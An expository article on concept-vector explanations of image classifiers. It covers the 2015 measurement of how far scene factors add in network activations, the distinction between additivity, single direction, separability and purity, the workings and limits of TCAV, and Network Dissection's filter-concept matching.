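# Concept-vector explanations of image classifiers and the assumption that concepts are linear directions

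## Scene factors as directions, and the 2015 measurement of how far they add

Concept-vector explanations use ordinary words to describe what an image classifier responds to. An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "zebra". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which compute thousands of unnamed intermediate numbers before returning a label. A concept-vector method takes a concept, such as "striped", and uses labelled example images to find a direction in the space of those numbers that represents the concept. A user can then check how much the label "zebra" depends on movement in that direction.

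Concept-vector methods rely on the linear scene-factor assumption. Scene factors are properties of a scene that can vary separately, such as the colour of a chair or the camera angle. The assumption is that each factor makes its own contribution to the network's activations and that these contributions add, so one direction can represent one concept wherever it appears. *Understanding deep features with computer-generated imagery* (Aubry and Russell, 2015) measured how far this holds in three networks of the time. Later explanation methods use several versions of the assumption. These versions are not equivalent, so evidence for one can be weak evidence for another.

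### Activations, directions and flat boundaries

A neural network for images is a chain of layers. The first layer receives the pixel values. Each later layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple non-linear function to them, commonly one that replaces negative values with zero. Training sets the weights. The last layer outputs one score per class, and the highest-scoring class becomes the label.

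A layer's activations are the numbers it computes for one image. In AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet recognition contest in 2012, the second-to-last layer (fc7) has 4,096 activations. Together they give the coordinates of a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, just as two numbers give a point on a map. Images that produce similar activations lie close together in this space.

A direction in the space is a vector with one entry for each activation, where each entry is the amount that activation changes per step. Reading along a direction means multiplying each activation by the matching entry and adding up the products (the dot product). The result is a single number that measures how far the point lies in that direction. Moving along a direction means adding a multiple of the vector to the activations. A vector that works well for reading may not work well for moving.

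A linear classifier measures activations along one direction, given by a vector w. It computes the dot product of the activations with w, adds a constant, and labels the image "striped" if the result is positive. The points where the result is zero form a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three). The vector w is perpendicular to this hyperplane and is called its normal. If some hyperplane separates the activations of all striped images from those of all other images, the concept is linearly separable.

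The last layer of a classifier is a set of such weighted sums, one for each class, so training pushes the activations just before it into an arrangement that flat boundaries can divide by class. This does not guarantee that flat boundaries can also divide the activations by stripes or viewpoint, because the network had no labels for those.

### Splitting the activations by averaging

Measuring how a change of viewpoint affects the activations requires pictures in which only the viewpoint changes. Photographs rarely meet this condition, so Aubry and Russell rendered their own pictures from a public collection of 3D computer models: 1,261 chairs, 485 cars, 701 sofas, 191 toilets and 258 beds. They sampled 36 angles around the object with the camera 10 degrees above it, 36 positions in the frame, 40 sizes, 36 positions of the light and 125 colours. They use "style" to mean which model is shown,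 for example a particular office chair.

They fed the pictures to three trained networks: AlexNet; Places, which has AlexNet's architecture but was trained on images of scenes; and a network from Oxford's VGG group. They recorded the activations at three layers, from shallowest to deepest: pool5, fc6 and fc7.

The calculation takes pairs of factors, for instance every chair at every angle. Write F(θ) for the activations of the scene with factor values θ, after subtracting the average over all the pictures. For a factor k and one of its values t, the marginal feature F_k(t) is the average of F over all pictures in which factor k has the value t. The marginal feature of a 40-degree view is thus the average over every chair at 40 degrees. Differences between individual chairs largely cancel, and what stays is the average contribution of the angle. The activations of any one picture then split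 as follows:

F(θ) = F_1(θ_1) + F_2(θ_2) + … + F_N(θ_N) + Δ(θ)

The last term, Δ, is the interaction residual: whatever is left over once the separate contributions have been added up. Because the pictures cover every combination of factor values, the terms on the right are uncorrelated and each averages to zero. Their variances therefore add as well:

var(F) = var(F_1) + … + var(F_N) + var(Δ)

Variance here means the average squared distance from the mean. Dividing by var(F) gives each factor, and the residual, a percentage of the total.

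The equation holds for any network because Δ is defined as whatever the other terms leave out, so only the size of this residual is evidence about additivity. If Δ is zero, turning the camera shifts the activations by the same vector for every chair, which is what additivity means. If instead each combination of 1,261 chairs and 36 angles had its own independent random vector, the residual would account for about 97% of the variance.

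A small example shows the arithmetic. Take two factors, a and b, each of which is either −1 or +1, and suppose that a layer has three activations:

(a, b, g·ab)

The number g sets the strength of the interaction. The four possible scenes produce the points (1, 1, g), (1, −1, −g), (−1, 1, −g) and (−1, −1, g), and their mean is zero. Averaging the two scenes with a = +1 gives (1, 0, 0), so the marginal feature of a is (a, 0, 0). In the same way the marginal feature of b is (0, b, 0). The residual is (0, 0, g·ab). The three variances are 1, 1 and g², and the residual's share is

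g² / (2 + g²)

The factors add perfectly when g = 0. The residual is one third of the variance when g = 1 and 82% when g = 3.

### How large the residual was

The shares for viewpoint against style are averages over the five kinds of object and three changes of view: rotating the object, shifting it in the frame and changing its size.

| Network | Layer | Viewpoint | Style | Interaction residual |
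|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | pool5 | 26.4% | 28.2% | 45.0% |
| AlexNet | fc6 | 19.4% | 40.3% | 40.3% |
| AlexNet | fc7 | 15.6% | 49.4% | 35.0% |
| Places | pool5 | 26.8% | 26.8% | 46.8% |
| Places | fc6 | 21.4% | 39.1% | 39.5% |
| Places | fc7 | 17.8% | 49.4% | 32.9% |
| VGG | pool5 | 21.2% | 26.4% | 52.4% |
| VGG | fc6 | 16.4% | 44.3% | 39.3% |
| VGG | fc7 | 12.3% | 56.2% | 31.5% |

At pool5 the residual is the largest of the three parts in every network. At fc7 it falls to about a third, close to the example above with g = 1. Aubry and Russell concluded that a sum of separate contributions can often approximate the activations, especially in the higher layers, and that style and viewpoint are easier to separate in those layers.

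The same averages also support a less favourable reading. When a single chair is turned, its activations move by the average effect of turning plus an effect peculiar to that chair, so the variance of the movement is the viewpoint share plus the residual share. For AlexNet at fc7 this sum is 50.6% of the total variance, and the part common to all chairs, 15.6%, is only 31% of the sum. From pool5 to fc7, the common part falls from 37% to 31% for AlexNet, from 36% to 35% for Places and from 29% to 28% for VGG. These ratios are approximate because they are calculated from averages. The residual shrinks with depth because the higher layers respond less to viewpoint overall, and their remaining response is no more uniform across objects than that of the lower layers.

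The pictures of rotation fit this. At pool5, the features of a car facing left are close to those of the same car facing right, because the two views look very similar, while the features of left-facing and right-facing chairs are far apart.

The effects of colour and style are closer to additive than those of viewpoint and style. When object colour varies along with style, the residual at fc7 is about 24% in all three networks, and when background colour varies instead, it is between 20% and 24%. The residual does not always fall with depth. In AlexNet, it rises from 20.3% at pool5 to 23.5% at fc7 for object colour, and from 19.0% to 23.9% for background colour. Even a low residual can be larger than the additive effect of one of the factors. In VGG at fc7, the residual accounts for 20.4% of the variance, compared with 14.3% for background colour and 65.3% for style.

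How well a factor adds depends on what it is combined with, and two colours in the same picture interact more than a colour and a chair model do. In a simpler test with a coloured square on a background of another colour, the residual at fc7 was 35.5% in Places, 40.8% in AlexNet and 42.9% in VGG.

Aubry and Russell repeated the viewpoint measurement with AlexNet on photographs instead of rendered models. They used ETH-80, which has 80 objects in eight categories, each photographed from 41 viewpoints. The residual was 43.0% at pool5, 42.0% at fc6 and 40.0% at fc7, the same trend as for the rendered objects but much weaker. Each category has only ten objects, so the viewpoint averages still include some features of individual objects, and these figures are if anything too low. In a separate check, they matched 1,000 photographs of chairs to the nearest rendered view. The orientation was correct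 to within 20 degrees for 60% of the photographs at pool5 and 26% at fc7. This supports the use of rendered images and confirms that information about viewpoint fades in the higher layers.

Aubry and Russell also counted how many perpendicular directions, or dimensions, it takes to capture 95% of the variance of each factor's marginal features. Viewpoint needs eight to ten at pool5 and about six at fc7. Style needs between 121 and 182 at pool5, and at fc7 it still needs 55 in Places and more than 90 in the other two networks. Pictures of a single uniform colour need about 20 dimensions, and in AlexNet and Places the two strongest arrange the colours much like a colour wheel. A single direction cannot represent position around a wheel. An additive factor can therefore spread over many directions, and finding that factors add does not show that each has a single direction.

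### Four claims that later methods draw on

Researchers often discuss these ideas as the "linear representation hypothesis". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) credits a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues with popularizing the phrase as the claim that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. According to *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), there is still no agreement on the correct formulation: the hypothesis can mean that each feature has a one-dimensional direction, or that the representations of two features add and scale. For explanations of image classifiers, it helps to distinguish four claims.

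| Claim | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Additivity | Changing one factor shifts the activations by the same vector whatever the other factors are | How many directions the shifts of a many-valued factor take up |
| Single direction | Everything a concept contributes lies along one line | Whether the size or the sign of the shift depends on other factors |
| Linear separability | A hyperplane divides activations with the concept from those without it | How the activations are arranged on either side |
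| Purity | A concept vector carries its labelled concept and nothing else | Whether moving along the vector has the same effect as changing the concept in the scene |

Additivity implies a single direction only for a factor with two values, such as "striped" and "not striped", because there is then just one shift, from absent to present. The shifts for a factor with more values need not share a single direction, as the figures for style and viewpoint show.

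A factor can act along a single direction without its effect being additive. Suppose the activations are (a(1 + 2b), b), with a and b again −1 or +1. Changing a alters only the first number, so its effect always lies along one line. But switching a from −1 to +1 moves the point 6 units to the right when b is +1 and 2 units to the left when b is −1. The scenes with a = +1 lie at (3, 1) and (−1, −1), and those with a = −1 lie at (−3, 1) and (1, −1). The segment joining the first pair crosses the segment joining the second, so a is not linearly separable either.

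Additivity does not guarantee linear separability either, at least when a layer has few dimensions. If a layer had the single activation a + 2b, with a and b each equal to −1 or 1, the factors would add perfectly, but the four scenes would lie at −3, −1, 1 and 3 with the values of a alternating, so no single threshold could separate the two values of a. For a two-valued additive concept, a flat boundary is certain to exist if the concept's shift lies outside the span of the other factors' shifts. This condition is easy to satisfy in a layer with thousands of dimensions and few factors.

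The opposite inference, from separability to additivity, also fails. It is the one that matters most for explanation methods, because the accuracy of a linear classifier is easy to measure. In the example (a, b, g·ab), the plane where the first activation is zero separates the scenes by a perfectly for any g. The classifier is still perfect at g = 3, where interaction accounts for more than four fifths of the variance. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) give a general reason in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*. Correct classification only requires each point to stay inside its own region, so one can move points within their regions until no sum of separate contributions fits them. The paper constructs cases with perfect linear classification in which an additive model explains as little as 0.32 of the variance. *Do vision models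 know that three is three?* (2026) similarly reports that linear separability is widespread in modern vision models but does not guarantee a consistent direction for changing a concept.

Purity is more directly linked to separability. If the reading along a vector depends only on whether the concept is present, a threshold on that reading separates the images. But the other three claims together do not make a given concept vector pure. Suppose factor a shifts the activations along (1, 0) and factor b shifts them along (1, 1). Both factors add, each has a single direction, and both are separable, yet the reading along (1, 0) depends on b as well as a. The vector whose reading depends only on a is (1, −1), because it is perpendicular to the shift that b causes. The vector for detecting a therefore differs from the vector along which a shifts the activations.

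Even a pure vector can misrepresent the effect of changing a concept. When the activations are (a, b, g·ab), projecting them onto (1, 0, 0) gives a exactly. But suppose we add (2, 0, 0) to imitate changing a from −1 to +1 in a scene with b = +1. This moves the activations from (−1, 1, −g) to (1, 1, −g), while the real scene with a = +1 and b = +1 lies at (1, 1, g). Unless g is zero, no scene produces (1, 1, −g). The effect on a class score can also be wrong. If the score is the sum of the first and third activations and g = 2, changing a from −1 to +1 in the scene raises the score by 6 when b = +1 and lowers it by 2 when b = −1, whereas adding (2, 0, 0) raises it by 2 in both cases.

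The network can also use the interaction as information. When g = 0, the four scenes are the corners of a square, and no straight line separates the scenes in which a and b agree from those in which they differ (the section "Concepts that no single direction captures" covers such cases). When g is not 0, the third activation separates the two groups.

### Measurements in newer networks

Recent measurements cover newer networks than AlexNet, such as CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, and DINO, which learned from images without labels. Uselis and colleagues applied the averaging method to both families and to SigLIP, a relative of CLIP. They used three controlled image collections, each with four to seven factors and one image for each combination of factor values. They report R², the share of the variance explained by the sum of the factors' separate contributions, which is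 one minus the residual's share. R² was between 0.4 and 0.6 for the trained networks and between 0.12 and 0.42 for a baseline with random weights.

These figures are not directly comparable with those of 2015, because Uselis and colleagues first discarded every direction that linear classifiers for the labelled factors did not use, then rescaled the rest to have equal variance. In an artificial case where the activations carried no information about one of two factors, R² was 0.991 without the rescaling and 0.564 with it. The 2015 shares had no such correction, so a dominant factor like style can make the activations look more additive than they are. The random baseline also shows that part of the additivity is present before any training. Aubry and Russell tested only trained networks, so they could not measure that part separately.

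Other results of the 2026 study fit the assumption better. The average cosine between the shifts of different factors, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means parallel, was about 0.1 in trained networks and 0.32 in the random one. Nearly perpendicular shifts make it easier to find a nearly pure vector. Factors with an order, such as size, needed four dimensions at most and often only one or two, while unordered factors, such as the kind of animal, needed more. This matches the earlier contrast between viewpoint and style, but in much newer networks.

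Uselis and colleagues give one reason why activations would be additive. They consider linear classifiers trained by gradient descent on different small selections of combinations of two-valued factors. They prove that if all these classifiers must label every combination correctly and agree in their probabilities, the activations must be additive, with perpendicular shifts. Real networks only partly meet this ideal. Among the networks tested, those with higher R² were also more accurate on combinations that were not in the classifiers' training data.

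In an earlier experiment, *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained a ResNet-50 from scratch and varied the share of possible combinations (of colour and shape, say) in its training images. Once the images included roughly a quarter of the combinations, a linear classifier could read both factors from the network's activations with full accuracy. R² rose above 0.8 only when they included more than about three quarters. Between those two levels of coverage, concepts are separable but not yet additive. More images of combinations already covered did little to improve accuracy on new ones. Everyday photographs leave out most combinations, which gives some reason to expect ordinary classifiers to fall in that middle range.

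Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, described CLIP's activations for scenes with two objects as a sum of vectors for the individual properties present, with a separate vector for each property in each of the two positions. The sum explained 0.71 of the variance, against 0.34 in an untrained network, but it cannot express which colour belongs to which object. When Uselis and colleagues subtracted the property vectors, the accuracy of a linear classifier for single properties fell from 0.94 to 0.05, while that of a classifier for whole objects fell only from 0.96 to 0.85. The residual therefore still contained information about which properties go together, much as the third activation in the example contains the product ab. An untrained network showed the same pattern at lower accuracy, so training is not its only source.

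Researchers still use the averaging step. *Uncovering and Shaping the Latent Representation of 3D Scene Topology* (2026) models an object's activations as the sum of an identity part and a position part, and estimates the identity part by averaging over randomised scenes. To isolate position, it then removes the directions spanned by these identity averages. Under the 2015 decomposition, the remainder can also include interactions between the object and its place in the scene.

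Recent evidence also suggests that the representation of viewpoint, the factor with the large residual in 2015, depends on the object. *Beyond the Training Cameras* (2026) tested trained vision models on scanned real objects and found none with a plane in activation space that represented viewing direction for all objects. Each pair of objects had its own plane, which explained about a quarter of the variance on a held-out circle of views of the same scene. A readout fitted to that one scene still recovered the viewing direction to within a few degrees when the camera stayed within the range of views used to fit it.

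## TCAV and the sensitivity of a prediction to a concept vector

If a linear classifier can separate striped from unstriped images in some layer, the layer's activations contain information about stripes. But the network may not use that information when it computes the score for "zebra". In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017; conference version 2018) proposed Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) to find out whether a class score depends on a concept. The method leaves the trained network unchanged and works for concepts that were not among the network's training labels.

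Kim and colleagues define an interpretation of a model as a function g between two vector spaces. The first represents the model's state, such as its activations, and the second represents the concepts people think in. They call the interpretation "a linear interpretability" when g is linear. Linearity is therefore part of how they define the method, but it may not suit a particular network and concept.

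### From example images to a score

The user first collects images that show the concept, such as photographs of striped objects, and a second set of random images. The user then runs both sets through the network and records the activations at one chosen layer. In a convolutional network, these activations form a grid with several channels at each position, and TCAV flattens this grid into one long vector.

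A linear classifier then learns to tell the two sets of activations apart. Logistic regression is the prominent choice in the official TCAV code, according to *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025). It fits a hyperplane by adjusting predicted probabilities. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the unit vector normal to this hyperplane that points towards the concept examples. A different set of random images would give a somewhat different CAV (see "How the examples and the fitting method change a concept vector").

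The next step measures how the class score responds to a small movement along the CAV. Write f(x) for the layer's activations on image x, v for the CAV, and h for the rest of the network, which turns the activations into the score for one class. The sensitivity of that score to the concept is the directional derivative

S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Each entry of the gradient ∇h is the rate at which the class score changes as one activation increases. The dot product of ∇h with v, S(x), is the rate at which the score changes as the activations move along the CAV. A positive S(x) means a tiny step towards "striped" would raise the zebra score for this image.

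The TCAV score is the share of the class's images with positive sensitivity:

TCAV score = (number of class images with S(x) > 0) / (number of class images)

If S(x) is positive for 90 of 100 zebra photographs, the score is 0.9. Even a meaningless set of images yields a CAV, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with many random sets and test whether the scores differ consistently from 0.5 (see "Sanity checks for concept attributions").

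Related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have CAVs that point in similar directions. For these cases, Kim and colleagues introduced relative CAVs, which replace the random images with examples of competing concepts. For a relative CAV for stripes, the user trains a linear classifier to separate striped images from a mixture of dotted and meshed ones. Projecting an image's activations onto this vector measures whether the image is more striped than dotted or meshed.

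Relative CAVs also change the meaning of the TCAV score. With only two concepts, swapping them reverses the CAV and therefore the sign of every sensitivity. The two concepts' scores therefore add up to 1 unless some sensitivities are exactly zero, so one concept can score high even if the class depends little on either.

### Where the four claims enter

TCAV relies on linear separability when the user fits the classifier. Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, point out that TCAV implicitly assumes that a hyperplane can separate the concept labels in some layer. The user can easily check this by measuring the classifier's accuracy on new examples. Kim and colleagues support their approach with earlier experiments in which simple linear classifiers found meaningful directions. Those experiments are evidence for separability but much weaker evidence for the other three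 claims.

TCAV represents a concept by the normal to the linear classifier's decision boundary, and this step introduces the assumption that the concept is a single direction. For stripes, one vector then represents everything they contribute to the activations, whether they are thin or broad, on fur or on cloth.

The derivative in TCAV relies on concepts being additive. TCAV moves the activations of every image in the class slightly along the same vector and treats this as adding a little of the concept. This is accurate if the concept shifts the activations in the same way in every image.

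The purity of a concept vector matters when the user attributes the measured sensitivity to a named concept. If the "striped" vector also responds to grass, some of that sensitivity may be to grass. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes such vectors as entangled (see "Concept vectors that mix concepts, change between layers or depend on position").

TCAV also takes a vector trained to detect a concept and uses it as a direction for changing the activations, which can cause errors even when the factors' effects are exactly additive. In the earlier example with shifts (1, 0) for a and (1, 1) for b, let the class score equal the second activation. Changing a has no effect on this score. But the CAV for a is (1, −1), normalized to about (0.71, −0.71), so the sensitivity is −0.71 for every image. The TCAV score is therefore 0, and a user would conclude that a always counts against the class.

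### The original experiments

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on the image classifiers GoogLeNet and Inception V3. Many results matched common sense. For example, red mattered for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. Using only 30 search-engine pictures per concept, TCAV ranked arms as the most important of the tested concepts for dumbbells. Other results pointed to biases in the training data, such as a strong link between the concept "female" and the class "apron". Most of these comparisons used relative CAVs, so they rank concepts within a chosen set.

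The linear classifiers were highly accurate throughout the network for simple concepts such as colours, while their accuracy for objects and people rose in the higher layers. Kim and colleagues take this as a rough lower bound on where a network learns each concept. However, accuracy only shows where a flat boundary can separate the concept, and earlier layers may contain the same information in a form that a linear classifier cannot detect.

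Kim et al. also sorted images by the angle between their activations and a CAV. Among pictures of stripes, those most similar to the concept "CEO" were pinstripes. Among pictures of neckties, the three most similar to "model women" all showed women. Sorting helps users see what a CAV captures from its examples, including associations they did not intend.

Kim and colleagues tested the scores against an approximate ground truth in a controlled experiment. They built a dataset of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a one-word caption written into each picture. The noise level was how often a random word replaced the correct one. They trained four networks, each at a different noise level, so that a network could learn to rely on the picture, the caption or both. They then tested each network on images without captions to see how well it could classify from the picture alone. A drop in accuracy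 meant that the network had relied on the caption.

They trained one set of CAVs on pictures of each class and another on captions surrounded by shuffled pixels. For cabs, all four networks were accurate without captions, and the TCAV score was higher for the picture than for the caption in all four. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose with the noise level, and so did the TCAV score for the picture. This is the paper's best evidence that the scores track what a network uses. But it covers only a few classes and two concepts that occupy separate parts of the image, so it does not test concepts that interact as closely as colour and material do. Accuracy without captions is also an indirect measure of what a network uses, because a network that can classify images accurately without captions may still use them when present.

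Kim and colleagues used the same networks to compare TCAV with saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a prediction. They recruited 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and used the networks trained with 0% and 100% noise. Each person completed six tasks, one for each combination of three classes and two types of saliency map. In each task, they saw four images with their maps and rated, on ten-point scales, how important the picture and the caption were to the network. Participants identified the more important concept only 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

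The result is evidence against using these saliency maps to answer this question. It does not show that people understand TCAV better, because the participants rated only saliency maps, and their ratings were compared with TCAV's numerical output.

The medical example was a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). Doctors grade it by looking for signs such as microaneurysms (small bulges in the retina's blood vessels) and scars from laser treatment. For level 4, TCAV gave high scores to the relevant signs and a low score to an irrelevant one.

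For level 1, one type of aneurysm had a relatively high score, although doctors associate it with a more severe level. The network also often graded level-1 images as level 2. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the model to de-emphasise the aneurysm for level 1. Giving the aneurysm too much weight could plausibly explain the grading errors, but Kim and colleagues did not test this by removing it from images or by changing the network.

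### What counting signs leaves out

The TCAV score is the fraction of a class's images for which the sensitivity is positive, so it ignores the size of the sensitivities. Suppose one concept has a sensitivity of 0.001 on every image of a class, and another has a sensitivity of 5 on 60% of the images and −0.001 on the rest. The first concept scores 1 and the second scores 0.6, though the second has a far larger effect. Kim and colleagues note that the score depends only on the sign and that a different measure could include the size.

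One reason to prefer the sign of a sensitivity to its size is that the size depends on how the layer scales the concept. Bai and colleagues show this with a small network whose output is 0.1 times a first concept plus a second. In a hidden layer where a unit step corresponds to 100 units of the first concept, length-one CAVs give sensitivities of 10 and 1, although the true rates are 0.1 and 1. Both signs are still correct. They also found that such rescaling made little difference in trained bird classifiers, so the extreme case may be rare.

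Counting signs creates a different problem when a concept has little or no effect. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) observe in *α-TCAV* that zero and negative sensitivities both count as 0, so a neutral concept can look like one that lowers the class score. Small errors in the CAV also determine the sign when the true sensitivity is near zero. More example images make the CAV more stable, but the sign for a neutral concept remains random, however small the errors become.

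Schnoor and colleagues' alternative replaces each count of 0 or 1 with Φ(αS), where S is the image's sensitivity and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 1/2 at zero. The number α controls how steep the curve is, and a very large α gives the original TCAV score. For a calibrated version, they divide each image's sensitivity by its uncertainty, estimated from how much the CAV varies between samples of examples. An image whose gradient is zero gets the neutral value 1/2.

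If only a linear layer follows the chosen layer, the gradient of the class score is the same vector for every image. All images then have the same sensitivity to the concept, so the TCAV score, normally a share of images, can only be 0 or 1. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) saw this in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, where 95.8% of the TCAV scores were exactly 0 or 1 under the default settings of Captum, a public library of explanation methods.

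TCAV scores tend to become more extreme closer to the output, as the remaining layers become more nearly linear. Kim and colleagues treat scores in the last layers as evidence of more direct influence on the prediction, and they report that a racial concept gave a stronger signal for "ping-pong ball" in layers closer to the output. Some of that increase may have nothing to do with the concept.

### What happens over a larger step

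The derivative measures the effect of an infinitely small step, but adding stripes to an animal is a large change. The class score may rise at first and then fall, or respond only after the activations have crossed a threshold. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (Pfau, Young and colleagues, 2021) therefore proposed taking a finite step along the CAV and measuring the change in the class probability.

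They compared both measures with the effect of changing the image. In one experiment, they increased the contrast of cancerous tissue in microscope images and trained an Inception V3 network on them, so that contrast became a clue to the diagnosis. They then changed the contrast of each test image by 3% and recorded how the prediction changed. For pairs of images, they checked whether each measure correctly identified which prediction had changed more.

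At an early layer, the finite step ordered 92% of the pairs correctly, while TCAV's derivative ordered only 45% correctly, slightly worse than guessing. Pfau and colleagues concluded that the derivative failed even for small changes. The gap was smaller at three deeper layers, where the derivative was correct for 68% to 70% of pairs and the finite step for 83% to 91%. The test is harsher than TCAV's normal use, since the TCAV score summarizes a whole class and does not rank single images.

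A second experiment used pictures of clothing with artificial textures, such as spirals and zigzags. The finite step ordered 64% of pairs correctly, compared with 53% for the derivative. To explain the weaker result, Pfau and colleagues measured how well a single direction could reproduce the shifts in activation that the image changes caused. Its accuracy by their measure was 80% to 84% for contrast in the two deepest layers tested, but only 24% to 44% for textures across all four layers. The shifts could differ in length and still share a direction, so this tests the single-direction claim but not full additivity. A finite step helps when the later layers are non-linear, but the user still has to choose one direction for the step.

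### A concept that matters in every image but has zero sensitivity

TCAV can miss a concept completely, as the earlier toy example shows when g = 1. The activations are then (a, b, ab), with a and b each −1 or +1. If the class score equals the third activation, the class consists of scenes in which a and b agree.

To find a CAV for a, the classifier has to separate these points:

| a | b | Activations | Class score |
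|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | (1, 1, 1) | 1 |
| +1 | −1 | (1, −1, −1) | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | (−1, 1, −1) | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | (−1, −1, 1) | 1 |

The boundary with the widest margin is the plane where the first activation is zero. Its normal, the CAV for a, is (1, 0, 0), and the classifier is correct for all four scenes. The gradient of the class score is (0, 0, 1) everywhere, so the sensitivity is

S = (0, 0, 1) · (1, 0, 0) = 0

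for every scene, and the TCAV score is 0. Yet changing a from −1 to +1 raises the class score by 2 when b is +1 and lowers it by 2 when b is −1. In every scene that belongs to the class, switching a to its other value lowers the score from 1 to −1 and takes the scene out of the class.

The user wanted to know whether the prediction depends on a, and it does in every case. An answer of zero is correct only as an average over b, because the two effects of changing a cancel out. The classifier's high accuracy does not reveal this dependence, because it measures only whether a is readable.

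With a finite number of examples, the CAV would not be exactly (1, 0, 0). If its third entry were slightly positive, every sensitivity would be positive and the TCAV score would be 1, and if it were slightly negative, the score would be 0. Over many repetitions the average would be close to 0.5, which TCAV's significance test treats as no relation between the concept and the class.

Taking a finite step does not solve the problem, because moving any distance along (1, 0, 0) leaves the third activation and the class score unchanged. In a real scene, changing a also changes the product ab, but the CAV does not include that change.

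Choosing an earlier layer can help. Suppose an earlier layer has only the activations (a, b), and later layers multiply them to get the class score. The CAV for a is (1, 0), the gradient is (b, a), and the sensitivity is b, which has the correct sign in every scene. But if both kinds of scene in the class are equally common, half the sensitivities are positive and half are negative. The TCAV score is the fraction of sensitivities that are positive, so it is 0.5 even though the class score depends on a in every scene.

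Bai and colleagues' method, Concept Gradient, replaces the CAV with the gradient of a trained concept model, divided by the gradient's squared length. The concept model need not be linear. In the example, the result depends on how this model computes a. If it takes a directly from the first activation, the sensitivity is again zero. It can also compute a by multiplying the second and third activations, since b · ab = a. The sensitivity is then b/2, which has the correct sign. Both models predict the concept perfectly, so we cannot use their accuracy to tell which one gives the better explanation.

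A TCAV score of 1 can mislead in a similar way. In the earlier example with g = 2, the class score is the sum of the first and third activations. The sensitivity is 1 for every scene, even though changing the value of a actually has opposite effects depending on the value of b.

### Current use

Researchers still use CAVs, but often compute the vector or measure its effect differently. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) uses a segmentation model to find image regions that show a concept, such as a yellow beak. It computes the CAV as the difference between the average activations of those regions and of regions showing other concepts. To measure how much a concept matters for one image, it blanks out the places where the concept appears and records the drop in the class probability. The method still relies on the assumption that one vector can locate a concept, but it uses this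 drop instead of TCAV's derivative to measure the concept's importance.

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, also represent concepts as vectors, but they object that sensitivity does not show whether a concept is necessary or sufficient for a prediction. They erase sets of concepts from the activations and look for the smallest sets whose erasure changes the prediction, or that preserve it when everything else is erased. Erasing several concepts together can reveal some dependencies that testing one concept at a time would miss.

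In medicine, TCAV is still mainly a research tool. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) describes the use of TCAV on tissue images as emerging and lists the assumption of linear separability among the method's limitations.

In a recent melanoma study, Rahman and colleagues tested TCAV on classifiers with known targets. They trained 16 classifiers, each to detect one of four features that doctors look for in skin lesions, such as pigmentation or blood vessel structures. They matched the training images with and without each feature as closely as possible on six other features. TCAV passed if the target's average score was both the highest and significant in at least six of eight settings.

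TCAV identified the target in 11 of the 16 classifiers. It failed on all four vision transformers, a newer type of network than those Kim and colleagues tested, and on one ResNet-50 trained on pigmentation. A method that used an image generator to change the feature in the picture identified the target in all 16. TCAV's ranking of the concepts also changed much more than the generator method's when Rahman and colleagues retrained a network of the same design from a different random starting point. The average rank correlation between such networks was 0.32 for TCAV and 0.88 for the generator method. Rahman and colleagues used their own variant of TCAV and partly attribute its weak results to the constant gradient in the last layers, so other layers or other ways of computing the CAV might do better.

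## Net2Vec and concepts as weighted combinations of filters

A TCAV concept vector has an entry for every channel at every position of a layer. Another family of methods uses only one number per channel, because a convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position. Each such set of weights is a filter, and its output is one channel, a coarse grid of activations called an activation map. High values mark where the filter responds, so researchers can lay the map over the image and compare it with an outline of the concept. The comparison shows how many filters it takes to represent a concept and whether the same filters help represent different concepts.

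### Network Dissection and the search for single filters

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) looked for single filters that match concepts. They merged five labelled image collections into one probe dataset, Broden (the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset), and added automatic labels for eleven colours. Broden covers 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, objects and scenes. Most of its labels apply to individual pixels, but texture and scene labels apply to whole images.

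For each filter k, Bau and colleagues find the threshold T_k that its activations exceed at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset. They enlarge the activation map to the size of the image and keep the region above the threshold, M_k(x). They then compare it with L_c(x), the region labelled with concept c. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), summed over images x:

IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

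IoU is 1 when the two regions coincide and 0 when they do not overlap. A filter counts as a detector for a concept if its IoU is above 0.04. This cut-off is lenient, because two regions of equal size reach it when they share about 8% of each region's area. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

They also asked people to judge the labels. In the last convolutional layer (conv5) of an AlexNet trained on scenes, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human-written ones for filters with an agreed human description. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%, respectively.

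Bau and colleagues then tested whether the filters are special directions in activation space. They randomly rotated the 256-dimensional space of conv5, so that each new axis mixed the old filters. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%, even though the rotation destroys no information, since the next layer could undo it and classify every image as before. Filters therefore match nameable concepts much more often than random directions do.

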